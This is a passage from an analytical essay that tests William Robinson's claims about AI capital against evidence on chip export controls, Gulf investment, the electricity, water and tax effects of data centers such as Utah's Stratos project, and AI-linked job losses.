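The number has since risen to 88 percent, according to a November 2025 report by McKinsey, the consulting firm whose survey was Stanford's source. But an organization counts as a user if it regularly uses AI in even one business function, such as marketing, and nearly two-thirds of the respondents had not begun to expand AI across their organizations. Most of them could probably have stopped using AI without going out of business.

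Surveys that include more small businesses give far lower figures. In mid-2025 the US Census Bureau found that only about 9 percent of American businesses had recently used AI to produce goods or services. That survey counts a company with ten employees the same as one with 10,000, so it understates AI's weight in the economy. McKinsey's respondents come disproportionately from large companies, so its figure overstates how many organizations use AI.

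Robinson also moves between AI and digital technology in general. In The Philosophical Salon he writes that every institution in the world depends on "the new digital technologies", and the case for dependence is much stronger for these technologies than for AI alone. A bank could work without a chatbot but hardly without databases and networks. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of the computing that other organizations rely on, so they had this kind of power before the AI boom.

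Dependence on AI will probably grow as organizations redesign work around it and lose employees who know how to work without it. Whether the owners of large data centers gain from this depends partly on what alternatives are available. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* points out that Chinese developers such as Z.ai are making advanced models smaller and cheaper to run. Their models are often open-weight, so anyone can download and run them on their own computers. A hospital with such a model could depend heavily on AI without relying much on any one AI company.

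The US government's position is different because it has given up some of its ability to develop technology itself. Phenomenal World reports that federal funding for research and development fell from nearly 2 percent of GDP in the mid-1960s to around 0.5 percent by the mid-2010s, while the large technology companies took over much of the planning and research. The government therefore has to listen to these companies even when they make no threats. This shift supports Robinson's account better than the adoption survey does.

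Robinson's most dramatic example is Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service. Robinson writes that US negotiators threatened in February 2025 to cut off Ukraine's access, which its army relied on, after Kyiv resisted American demands for minerals. Musk denied the reports. If they were true, they would show how dangerous it can be to depend on one supplier. But in Robinson's account American officials made the threat, so a government was using the power that came from a private company's satellites.

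### Capital's need for states

Many of Robinson's Marxist critics think he underestimates governments. The historian Ellen Meiksins Wood argued in *Empire of Capital* that companies can operate across borders only because territorial states enforce contracts, protect property and keep order for them. She thought this system of many states needed American military power to hold it together. Robinson attacked her book in *The Pitfalls of Realist Analysis of Global Capitalism*, accusing her of treating nation-states as if they were actors in their own right.

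Panitch and Gindin (2012), in *The Making of Global Capitalism*, argue that capitalists built the world market with the American state, which organized it and still rescues it in a crisis. After the 2008 financial crash, the Federal Reserve supplied other central banks with dollars. When the rating agency Standard & Poor's downgraded US government bonds in 2011, investors bought more of them because they still considered the bonds the safest place for their money.

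Panitch and Gindin agreed with Robinson that capitalists have become closely integrated across borders, and they saw no return to the national capitalist classes that supported fascism in Germany and Italy between the wars. They disagreed with him about how replaceable the United States is. If Robinson is right, transnational owners could get the protection they need from other governments as American power declines. Panitch and Gindin thought that no other state, including China, was close to being able to take over that role.

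Robinson answered critics of this kind in *Imperialism, Anti-Imperialism, and the Global Class Struggle* (2024), a symposium that Barbara Foley introduced in the Marxist journal *Science & Society*. He accepts that capital cannot expand without states and that the United States has done most to open the world to it. But he argues that American interventions have opened countries to investors of every nationality. He also points out that capital no longer flows only from the West. The Indian conglomerate Tata, for example, was the largest manufacturing employer in Britain in 2011.

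Robinson traces conflict between states to competing pressures on their officials, who need both to attract mobile capital and to keep support at home. The owners of that capital want low taxes and open borders, while voters may want protection from foreign competition. When the economy does badly, the need for voters' support can push officials into tariffs and confrontations that the owners of capital oppose.

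### Chips for China and the Gulf

The American restrictions on technology exports to China are Robinson's best example. The Biden administration limited China's access to advanced chips and restricted American investment in Chinese AI. Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm opposed these measures because they wanted to sell to China, so it is hard to argue that the government was simply doing what the companies asked.

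But three of the world's largest chip companies could not stop the restrictions from taking effect, even though the government is, on Robinson's account, structurally dependent on their class. The episode supports his view that owners and states have different interests, but weakens his claim that owners have the upper hand.

It is also hard to reconcile with his later work. In the symposium he wrote that there was "no evidence" that capital's search for new outlets drives rivalry between states. Two years later, in The Philosophical Salon, he blamed that search for the wars and disputes "shaking the world", without explaining why he had changed his mind.

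The Arab monarchies of the Persian Gulf, where American companies are building with local money, are a harder test. In the Truthout essay, Robinson writes that a $40 billion Saudi fund made the country the world's largest investor in AI in 2024. He again confuses a stock with a flow, because $40 billion was the fund's planned size, not the amount it invested that year. But Gulf money has become important. Phenomenal World reports that funding from the region for US AI companies increased fivefold in 2024. MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI.

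The Gulf states now want data centers at home as well. Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt complex, involves OpenAI, Nvidia, the American network company Cisco, the Japanese investor SoftBank and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, wants 6.6 gigawatts of AI computing by 2034. Owners from the United States, Japan and the UAE would profit from Stargate UAE, an arrangement close to what Robinson means by transnational capital.

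But none of them could start without the US government's permission. Under Biden, US officials persuaded G42 to give up its investments in Chinese technology companies and remove Huawei chips from its data centers, which cleared the way for a $1.5 billion deal with Microsoft in 2024. In 2025 the Trump administration scrapped Biden's broader system of chip export controls and allowed G42 to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. It later licensed Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest servers.

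That influence had limits. G42 passed its stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to another Abu Dhabi state company, and the UAE kept working with China on mobile networks and drones. Money also went in the other direction. Shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, representatives of the Abu Dhabi sheikh who oversees much of the emirate's AI investment paid $500 million for 49 percent of a cryptocurrency company led by the Trump and Witkoff families. Robinson could cite this as evidence that owners and officials are becoming the same people.

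According to Phenomenal World, the monarchies want profit but also hope that supporting an industry so important to the American economy will secure American protection for their rule. The Saudi chip deal followed a defense agreement with the United States that included F-35 fighter jets. A ruling family that invests for its own security may accept losses that could lead an ordinary investor to sell.

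During its war with the United States and Israel, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, which showed how little protection these investments had brought. Unlike money, a data center cannot be moved across a border in seconds, so it depends on a state's air defenses. This supports Wood's argument that capital needs armed states. It fits less well with Panitch and Gindin's view of the United States as the guarantor of capitalists everywhere, because the American government had helped start the war that put these investments at risk.

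The attack also hurt the supposed rulers in Robinson's account. Amazon and the Gulf monarchies should be among those who benefit most from American force in the region, yet they were exposed to the consequences of a war that Robinson attributes to the bloc's expansion. They may have misjudged the danger or had little influence over the decision to go to war. Robinson needs to show that the bloc wanted the war, but he infers this only from its need for resources and markets.

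Robinson responds to evidence of rivalry by arguing that owners and governments can compete fiercely and still share an interest in controlling workers and the poor. He notes that China trains police and security forces in 138 countries. Most governments and owners do want to limit strikes and protests, but even companies trying to put each other out of business can share that interest, so it does not show that they act together. The owners of China's large AI companies can belong to Robinson's transnational class, but they have no obvious place in a bloc that he describes as Silicon Valley, Wall Street and the Pentagon.

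## Who pays and who gains where data centers are built in the United States

Robinson says that the AI boom leaves people who live near data centers with depleted water, soaring utility bills, polluted air and noise. He gives no figures for these harms to American households, but researchers have studied some of them closely. The harms affect quite different groups. A higher electricity rate can affect everyone in a state, while noise affects a few streets, and some residents make money from a project that harms their neighbors.

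### How a data center changes household bills

An electric utility has fixed costs, such as power lines and plants, which it must pay however little electricity it sells, and variable costs, mainly fuel, which rise with sales. Regulators generally let it recover both from its customers, along with a profit on what it has invested.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost 4 cents each in fuel. It must charge an average of 14 cents. A data center then buys another 500 million kilowatt-hours a year. The utility runs some less efficient plants to serve it, which raises the average fuel cost to 4.5 cents. If the existing lines and plants can handle the load, the utility spreads the same $100 million over 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours, and the average price falls to about 11.2 cents. If it has to spend another $80 million a year on new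 lines and plants, the price rises to 16.5 cents. The price stays at 14 cents if the added spending is $42.5 million a year. A new customer lowers the average price if serving it adds less cost per kilowatt-hour than existing customers pay.

Households may still pay more in the break-even case, because regulators set separate rates for different kinds of customers. If the data center negotiated a price of 8 cents, the utility would have to collect the missing $30 million from everyone else, who would pay 17 cents. If the data center closed after five years, before the new equipment was paid off, the remaining customers would pay more than 18 cents.

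Some utilities protect other customers by requiring very large ones to sign long contracts with minimum payments. In *What Dominion's Residential Rates Would Have Been Without Data Centers* (2026), the consulting firm E3 concluded that a large customer under one such arrangement in Virginia would usually pay more than the cost of serving it. CloudHQ, a data center company, sponsored that work.

Many utilities also buy electricity on a wholesale market, where every seller typically receives the price of the most expensive plant needed at that moment. If buyers need 1,000 megawatt-hours in an hour and the most expensive plant charges $30 each, they pay $30,000. If a data center then needs another 100 megawatt-hours, which only a $40 plant can provide, all the plants receive $40, and the original buyers pay $10,000 more for the same electricity. That money goes to the owners of plants whose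 costs have not changed. Long-term contracts delay this increase until they expire.

### Evidence on electricity prices

The most ambitious study of past prices, *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford 2026), contradicts Robinson. It estimates that data centers slightly lowered average US electricity prices between 2015 and 2024. Companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, so a simple comparison of states could not establish this. The economists therefore looked for something that influenced where data centers went but did not otherwise affect electricity prices. They used the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state, adjusted for population and economic output. Internet cables often follow highways, and the 1947 planners could not have known what electricity would cost decades later.

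By this method, a 10 percent increase in data center capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4 percent. Capacity in the average customer's state grew by 160 percent between 2019 and 2024, which implies that prices were about 6 percent lower than they would otherwise have been.

Highway mileage is a fairly weak predictor of data center growth, although a statistical test designed for that problem still rules out a price increase. More seriously, mileage may be related to electricity prices for reasons other than data centers. States with a lot of open land, for example, have long highways and good sites for wind farms. Watten and Blanford work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from utilities.

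Other evidence mostly supports their claims about the past. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that electricity use grew greatly in North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska while inflation-adjusted prices fell. Business customers gained most, and households were no worse off. But according to E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), the laboratory found an exception in the region served by PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia, New Jersey and all or part of 11 other states. E3 also describes a Georgia Tech working paper that found that rates rose slightly on average in a group of counties after their first data center arrived.

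PJM pays power plant owners in advance to keep their plants available when demand is high. Its auction price for this service rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the resulting $14.7 billion cost to existing and expected data centers. Customers began paying the higher price in June 2025, after the period Watten and colleagues studied.

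Watten and colleagues warn that a shortage of new supply could reverse their result. The data centers in their study added 21.3 gigawatts nationwide in ten years. By contrast, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled 371 announced projects that would add 38.9 gigawatts by 2030 in Texas alone. In their main example, the projects raise household costs by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $197 a year for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. Higher wholesale prices account for 68 percent of the increase, and charges for transmission lines account for the rest.

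The increase depends partly on policy. It grows to 1.87 cents if data centers don't share the cost of transmission, and shrinks to 0.92 cents if developers can build new gas plants near the data centers. It would also be smaller if companies never build some of the announced projects, which seems likely.

Robinson's phrase "soaring utility bills" therefore applies more to PJM's recent problems, and to what could happen elsewhere if demand grows faster than supply. It doesn't describe what data centers did to most American households before 2025. *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) reports a forecast that data centers will use 9.5 to 15 percent of the country's electricity by 2030, up from about 4.5 percent. In March 2026 seven large technology companies signed a White House "Ratepayer Protection Pledge", but a household's protection will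 depend more on the rates that regulators set.

### Water for cooling

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Many data centers remove this heat by evaporating water, which carries away about 0.7 kilowatt-hours per liter but is lost to the local supply. Others reuse the same liquid, circulating it through sealed pipes and cooling it with fans. This saves water for the town but generally takes more electricity, which can add to the load on the grid.

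Mother Jones' *Most New US Data Centers Are Slated for Drought-Plagued Areas* (2026), a reprint of a Guardian analysis, puts data centers' water use at about 17 billion gallons in 2023 and up to 73 billion by 2028. These amounts are small for the United States, which withdrew an estimated 322 billion gallons a day in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey. At that rate, 73 billion gallons is less than six hours' worth. Power plants and factories return much of the water they withdraw, but even counting only water that is lost, such as through evaporation, data centers would account for well under 1 percent of the national total.

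The writer Andy Masley has used comparisons of this kind to argue that public alarm about AI's water use is badly exaggerated, and he is right about the national total. But water is heavy and expensive to move, so a surplus in Michigan doesn't help a town in Texas. According to the Guardian's analysis, a large data center can use 5 million gallons a day, as much as 50,000 people. In a town of 12,000, that would be about four times what the residents use. The same analysis cites an estimate that data centers could account for 9 percent of Texas's water use by 2040.

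Robinson's main evidence of local scarcity, a count of 517 drought-affected sites out of 809 (64 percent), also comes from the Guardian. But more than 60 percent of the contiguous United States was in drought when the Guardian published the figure, and a similar share of existing data centers were in affected areas. Developers choosing sites at random might have produced almost the same result. The comparison isn't exact, because one figure covers the previous year and the other a single moment, but it gives little sign that companies favor drought-affected areas.

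Drought is also measured against a place's own normal conditions, so a wet county can be in drought after a dry winter while a desert city with its usual rain is not. Water stress, which compares demand with supply over a longer period, is a better guide to lasting conflict. Tom's Guide's *1 in 4 data centers sits in a water-stressed area* gives a much smaller share on that measure. Neither count includes how much water each building uses, and a sealed cooling system in Arizona may do less harm than an evaporative one in Georgia.

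The count does support the more modest claim that many projects will need water where residents are already being asked to save it. The Guardian's analysis quotes the head of a company that helps ranchers track their water. He complains that officials tell ranchers not to waste any while a new competitor gets nearly unlimited access. Data center companies get cheap land and tax breaks by building in dry, thinly populated places, and the dry air corrodes their equipment less.

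### The global projections for 2030

Robinson's forecast of 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 and his figure of 9.3 trillion liters of water a year both come from *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report by Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026). Both figures cover all data centers. According to the Mail & Guardian's *AI's hidden environmental cost* (2026), AI used about 20 percent of data center electricity in 2025 and will use about 40 percent in 2030, or 378 terawatt-hours. Robinson's electricity figure is two and a half times that amount.

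He also calls the 9.3 trillion liters equivalent to the water needs of 1.3 billion people. That is about 20 liters per person per day, enough for drinking and the most basic cooking and washing. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), a UN press release on the findings, specifies the "basic annual domestic water needs" of people in sub-Saharan Africa, a qualification Robinson omits. At the roughly 100 gallons per American per day assumed in the Guardian's comparison, the same water would supply about 67 million people.

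Data centers also would not draw most of this water from local wells, because the figure is the water footprint of their electricity. It works out to almost 10 liters per kilowatt-hour and includes water used to generate power, which varies greatly with the source. Brazil's electricity, which relies on hydropower, has a water footprint nearly three times the world average. Tom's Hardware's *Most new U.S. AI data centers are being built in drought zones* cites an estimate that data center cooling will account for only about 4 percent of the additional water AI needs by 2050.

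Estimates for individual requests vary even more. The Guardian's analysis says a 100-word prompt uses about half a liter of water, but the UN University's assumptions imply about 4 milliliters for a typical text prompt, less than a hundredth as much. The two figures may assume different models and answer lengths, but campaigners can reach very different conclusions depending on which one they choose.

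### Air and noise

A data center that takes its power from the grid causes most of its air pollution at the power plants that supply it. It usually also has diesel generators, which operators run during power cuts and tests. Neighbors face much more pollution when the developer burns gas on site for power. Gas turbines emit fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone.

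Developers often choose gas because they would otherwise wait years for a large enough grid connection. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI began using gas turbines without air permits to power Colossus, the data center it opened in 2024. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which works with local opponents, counted 35 turbines in aerial images in spring 2025. In July the county health department issued a permit for 15. Air tests for the city had found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they left out ozone and were too brief to show how longer exposure affects residents' health.

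New Mexico's Supreme Court unanimously rejected an environmental group's challenge and let the air permit for an AI data center take effect in September (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*).

On-site power can also create a conflict between people who live near data centers and other electricity customers. In the Texas model by Zhou and colleagues, new gas plants near data centers cut the increase in household costs by 44 percent. Millions of customers would save a little money, while people living beside the plants would breathe more of the pollution. Their interests can conflict even if neither group owns any part of the AI industry.

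Data center noise comes from cooling fans, generators and turbines. Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, which advises the state legislature, found in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that the constant sound troubled some nearby residents but was generally not loud enough to damage hearing or break local ordinances. Such ordinances often work better against a loud party than a low hum that continues all night. The noise fades greatly with distance, so it affects relatively few people. Quieter equipment or a wider buffer would reduce the burden on them but add to the developer's costs.

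### Land

Data center developers in the United States usually buy or lease land, although Robinson writes that the transnational capitalist class "seizes" it. They often pay much more than the land is worth for farming. A farmer who owns 200 acres may be able to retire on the proceeds. But if she had been renting the land to another farmer, he can lose his livelihood and receive nothing from the sale. Some people who own nearby land may hope to sell next, while others lose their view and their quiet road.

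The word "seizes" is sometimes accurate. *70% of Americans don't want data centers built nearby* (Collins, 2026) describes the use of eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation, to obtain land for infrastructure that serves data centers. An owner in the path of a power line cannot simply refuse to sell. This is good evidence that the state uses its power on the industry's behalf, although the victims are property owners as well as workers.

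The Washington Post found that companies have built hundreds of data centers on farmland, shrubland and forest, with thousands more to come, according to CBS News' *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says*. The buildings take up a small part of the land the industry uses. The UN University estimates that electricity for data centers will have a land footprint of more than 14,500 square kilometers by 2030, mainly because of energy infrastructure and its supply chains.

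### Taxes

Local officials often welcome data centers for the property tax. A large one holds very expensive equipment and adds few schoolchildren or cars, so it can pay far more in tax than the local government spends on serving it. Building it also creates temporary construction jobs. But many states exempt the computers from sales tax, which can cancel out much of the public gain.

Suppose a company spends $300 million on a building and $700 million on servers that it will replace after five years. If the state exempts the servers from its 6 percent sales tax, it gives up $42 million. The county taxes property at 1 percent of its value each year. If the servers lose a fifth of their original value annually, the county collects about $36 million on the building and servers over the five years. The county and its schools gain substantially, but the state gives up more than they receive.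 When the company buys new servers, the state gives up the tax again.

This counts as a loss only if the company would have built there without the exemption. If it would have gone to another state, the $42 million would never have been collected, and the $36 million is a gain, minus the cost of local services. Companies have a strong incentive to say they would go elsewhere, and outsiders can rarely check.

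Virginia has the largest concentration of data centers and some of the best records on them. Its legislative auditors calculated that the sales tax exemption saved companies $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. In five counties and cities with established data centers, the industry provided from under 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue. Homeowners can benefit directly through lower tax rates, while tenants benefit from those rates only if landlords pass the saving on. Everyone can use better schools and parks.

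Data centers pay for a large share of public services in places such as Loudoun County, Virginia, so the AI Now Institute's claim of a "deep lack of evidence" that the expansion serves ordinary people is too sweeping there. But the revenue has not ended residents' doubts, and KSL's *Utah's Stratos project draws warnings from Virginia's 'Data Center Alley'* reports concern in Loudoun about the plans in Utah.

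Tax competition among states largely fits Robinson's idea of structural power. A state that ends its data center exemption risks losing projects to a neighbor, so states keep their exemptions even if they would all collect more by ending them together. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, reported in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year in tax revenue.

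### The Stratos Project

Robinson's largest American example, a data center in Utah, illustrates many of these trade-offs, but he wrongly described it as "under construction" in June 2026. Box Elder County had approved the project area in May, but in October the chief executive of the project's developer, O'Leary Digital, still described it as "in pre-development", according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*. Engineering and environmental studies were unfinished, and three lawsuits were pending.

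He also writes that it will cover twice as much land as Manhattan. The approved 40,000 acres are nearly three times Manhattan's land area, but most of them will remain undeveloped, according to the Utah Governor's Office's *FAQ on Stratos Project*. Almost three weeks before Robinson's essay appeared, Kevin O'Leary, the celebrity investor behind the project, also offered to give up 20,000 acres (Harris, 2026, *Kevin O'Leary says he'll shrink the Box Elder data center*). He made the offer after demands from the president of the state senate, who was facing public anger over the project.

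The project's maximum power capacity did not shrink along with its area. Utah Business (2026) reported a planned capacity of up to about 7.5 gigawatts in May, and KSL reported in October that it could eventually reach 9 gigawatts. The developer has limited the first phase to 1.5 gigawatts.

A gigawatt measures the rate of electricity use at a given moment, so a year's consumption depends on how many hours the complex runs:

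9 gigawatts × 8,760 hours = 78,840 gigawatt-hours, or about 79 terawatt-hours

Utah uses roughly 35 terawatt-hours a year. Running at full power all year, Stratos would use more than twice as much as the rest of the state, as New Lines Magazine's *The AI Boom Sparks a Rural Rebellion in Utah* also reports. It would probably use less, because a site with its own power plant needs spare generators and servers don't always run at their limit. Even at half power, it would use 39 terawatt-hours a year, slightly more than Utah does now. The first phase alone could use 13 terawatt-hours.

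The developer plans to generate this power on site, at first from natural gas. Utah's households would avoid paying for many new power lines, though such a large buyer could raise the price of gas. If gas supplied all 79 terawatt-hours, the plants would emit roughly 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The effect on local air quality would depend on the equipment and how much of the project the developer builds.

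Water was the residents' main concern, according to Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026). Many paid $15 each to file objections to the transfer of 1,900 acre-feet of water from a ranch to the project. They feared for the already vulnerable Great Salt Lake. The rancher would presumably gain from the transfer, while everyone around the lake would share the risk to it.

O'Leary Digital now says that the finished complex will consume less than 900,000 gallons of water a day, or about 1,000 acre-feet a year. That is as much as 9,000 people use by the Guardian's measure, which is hard to reconcile with Robinson's "vast amount", although it could still matter in a dry valley. To keep that promise, the developer must cool almost all of the servers without evaporating water, because evaporating 900,000 gallons a day would remove the heat from only about 100 megawatts of servers, around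 1 percent of the planned maximum. A new Utah law requires data centers to disclose their water use, so residents should be able to check whether the complex stays under the limit.

### Poor and Black neighborhoods

Black Agenda Report, a left-wing outlet, argues that when residents block a data center, the developer often looks for a place with less political power. It expects those places to have more Black, immigrant, poor or rural residents. If so, the protests Robinson celebrates could shift some of the burden onto people less able to resist it.

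Memphis fits this account well. xAI's Colossus data center is in the southwest of the city, near Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood that already had heavy industry. Unicorn Riot's *Data Centers, the Climate Crisis, and Community Defense*, an activist account, calls the area one of the poorest parts of one of the country's most impoverished cities. xAI may have chosen the site because a large empty factory was available. But factories and their pollution are not spread evenly across a city, so a company that only wants an industrial site can still add to an old racial inequality.

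Vineland, New Jersey, is a less clear case. Around two-fifths of its residents are Hispanic, and it is in one of the state's poorest counties. In 2025, Amsterdam-based Nebius agreed to supply Microsoft with $17.4 billion worth of computing from a new data center there. A data center in a poor city can therefore bring in large sums for companies based elsewhere, but the contract isn't evidence that developers chose Vineland because of who lives there, or of how its residents' losses compare with the city's gains.

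Other places don't fit this pattern. Loudoun County is among the richest in the country and has the world's best-known cluster of data centers. Box Elder County is mostly white and rural. To find out whether race or poverty affects where companies build, researchers would need to compare host neighborhoods with others that had similar land, power and internet connections but no data center. They would also need to measure pollution, because counting sites alone doesn't distinguish a quiet building in Loudoun from a gas-powered one in Memphis.

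When every household pays the same amount, poorer ones lose a larger share of their income. The $197 a year in the Texas example is about 1 percent of income for a household that earns $20,000 and about 0.1 percent for one that earns $200,000. Both households may be working class in Robinson's sense. If the richer one owns shares in a power company, it may get some of the money back.

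## What AI does to workers, from data labeling to lost jobs

The AI boom can hurt a household hundreds of miles from the nearest data center if someone in it loses a job or a raise. Robinson calls AI in its owners' hands an "instrument of class warfare" because he thinks it speeds up a loss of skill, security and jobs that was already under way. He expects a "jobs apocalypse" and also expects many people who keep working to become poorer.

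### Deskilling and how it differs from automation

The idea that capitalism takes the skill out of work owes most to Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he argued that managers separate the planning of work from its execution. A craftsman knows the whole job and decides how to do it. Managers study the job, take over the decisions, and divide the rest into simple tasks that a newcomer can learn quickly. Workers then have less control over their work and are easier to replace.

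Braverman borrowed part of his explanation from the 19th-century mathematician Charles Babbage, who pointed out that dividing a job lets an employer pay for skill only where the job needs it. Suppose the bakery's four bakers each earn $100 a day. Each spends a quarter of the day judging the dough and minding the oven, which takes years to learn, and the rest weighing, shaping and packing. The owner could give all the skilled work to one of them and replace the other three with newcomers at $60 a day. The daily wage bill would fall from $400 to $280, with four people still baking the same bread and no new machine.

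Automation removes labor, skilled or unskilled, as the kneading machine does. Under management by software, a program instead of a supervisor assigns tasks, times them and penalizes slow workers. The work may take as much skill as before. Employers often combine these methods. Once they divide a job into standard steps, a program can more easily coordinate the workers and eventually do some of the steps itself.

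Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer who works on Google projects for the contractor Accenture, described such a case in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity. An AI tool could not check all 400 of her team's style guidelines, which seemed to protect the writers' jobs. But the guidelines were then being cut to around 200. If Kirk is right that this was done to suit the tool, it doesn't have to become as good as the writers, because their employer or its client can lower the standard.

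Individual jobs can require less skill while the economy as a whole requires more. In the McKinsey forecast *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect roughly 60 percent of growing US employment to be in the best-paid two-fifths of jobs and more than 70 percent of declining employment to be in the worst-paid two-fifths. About 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certification, and only one in seven of the workers who need to move to other work could do so with little or no retraining. If the forecast is right, many displaced workers will lack the skills that the available jobs require, which is the opposite of the deskilling Braverman described.

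### What the layoff and construction figures count

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 corporate layoffs that US companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or discharge well over a million people in an ordinary month.

Goldman Sachs's count of AI-linked layoffs includes only announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI. It leaves out companies that stop hiring or don't replace people who leave. But it can also include cuts that AI didn't cause, since a chief executive may blame AI rather than admit to weak sales. Faisal (2026) reports in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* that the bank has not shown how it counts the layoffs.

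The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that employers attribute to AI, and its monthly figures vary widely. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable between those months, so the figures must depend heavily on when companies announce cuts and how they explain them. The longer trend is still upward. Employers attributed 121,401 cuts to AI in the first ten months of 2026, a fifth of all announced cuts, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025, according to 方 (2026), in *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均*, a Taiwanese report on AI and the US economy.

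Goldman also estimated that data centers have helped create a construction boom. Its economists found that employment in the kinds of construction most exposed to data centers was 319,000 jobs above the broader construction trend since 2022, up from 212,000 in the estimate that Fortune reported in June. The figure is the gap between actual and expected employment, not a count of workers on building sites.

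The 111,000 difference between the two numbers isn't a net gain in jobs from AI, because the layoffs are a running total, while the construction estimate counts jobs that exist at one time. Many of the people laid off have since found other work, and the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished. These jobs give building unions a reason to support data centers, but they are little help to workers without construction skills, such as graphic designers. Goldman's own model estimate of AI's net effect, as of June, was a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. Over a year that comes to 132,000 jobs, or less than 0.1 percent of US employment.

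### Jobs that companies never filled

Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report a much larger estimate, which tries to include people companies never hired. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present. If that trend had continued, the United States would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. It has about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer.

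The result depends on whether the old trend would have continued. If factors unrelated to AI cut annual white-collar employment growth by about two-thirds of a percentage point after 2019, they would account for the whole gap. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. A general slump would not produce that contrast. But April 2023 was only five months after the release of ChatGPT, and few companies had reorganized work around it by then. AI is therefore unlikely to have started the decline, though it could have prolonged it.

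Comparing kinds of work gives better evidence of AI's role. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the broader economy barely changed. Faisal reports an August finding by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent below its expected level. High interest rates alone would not explain why the youngest workers in these occupations did so badly. But technology companies, which are among the heaviest users of AI, also hired unusually large numbers of people during the pandemic, so the effects of AI and of that hiring are hard to separate.

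AI's effects on jobs are spreading. In August, Goldman's analysts wrote that the effects were confined to a narrow set of industries and workers. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by late October, a Goldman memo described them in finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

### Whether a "jobs apocalypse" is coming

The American job market at the end of 2026 is not an "apocalypse." Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, although he saw signs that AI was replacing some younger, less experienced ones (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects the current market, in which companies hire and dismiss few people, to last another year.

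But Goldman's economists think the layoffs have only been delayed. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies have historically put off automation layoffs until downturns, when they have to cut costs anyway, and that the bank estimates AI could displace one in 11 workers. Across the whole US workforce, that would be roughly 15 million people, about 70 times the number of layoffs in Goldman's count. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes scenarios from Anthropic, including one in which a fifth of white-collar jobs disappear in four years.

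Ramírez and colleagues expect the economy to create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but they estimate that 11 million workers (range 6 million to 16 million) may have to change occupation. The socialist Workers' Voice shares much of Robinson's hostility to the industry but dismisses the prediction that AI will replace most human labor as a fantasy of the technology's believers.

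The modest job losses so far are a poor guide to future losses, because only 25 percent of US workplaces used AI in the Census Bureau's latest survey and the technology is still improving quickly. But Robinson is wrong to present mass unemployment as a certain result of AI, when it is one of several plausible ones.

*Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that people who lose a job to AI take about five weeks longer to find another, and that those aged 35 and over are hit hardest. Marx thought that unemployed workers, whom he called the reserve army of labor, also weaken the position of people who still have jobs, because an employer can point to others waiting for work.

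### The work of training AI

Some people who can't find work in their own field end up training AI. Vermes's *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People* describes "Jen", who had an Ivy League doctorate but hadn't found a career job after more than a year. She was living with her sister and relying on food stamps when she took a $55-an-hour contract from Mercor, a company that finds workers for AI developers. About two weeks after her first project, Mercor told her group that the contract was ending.

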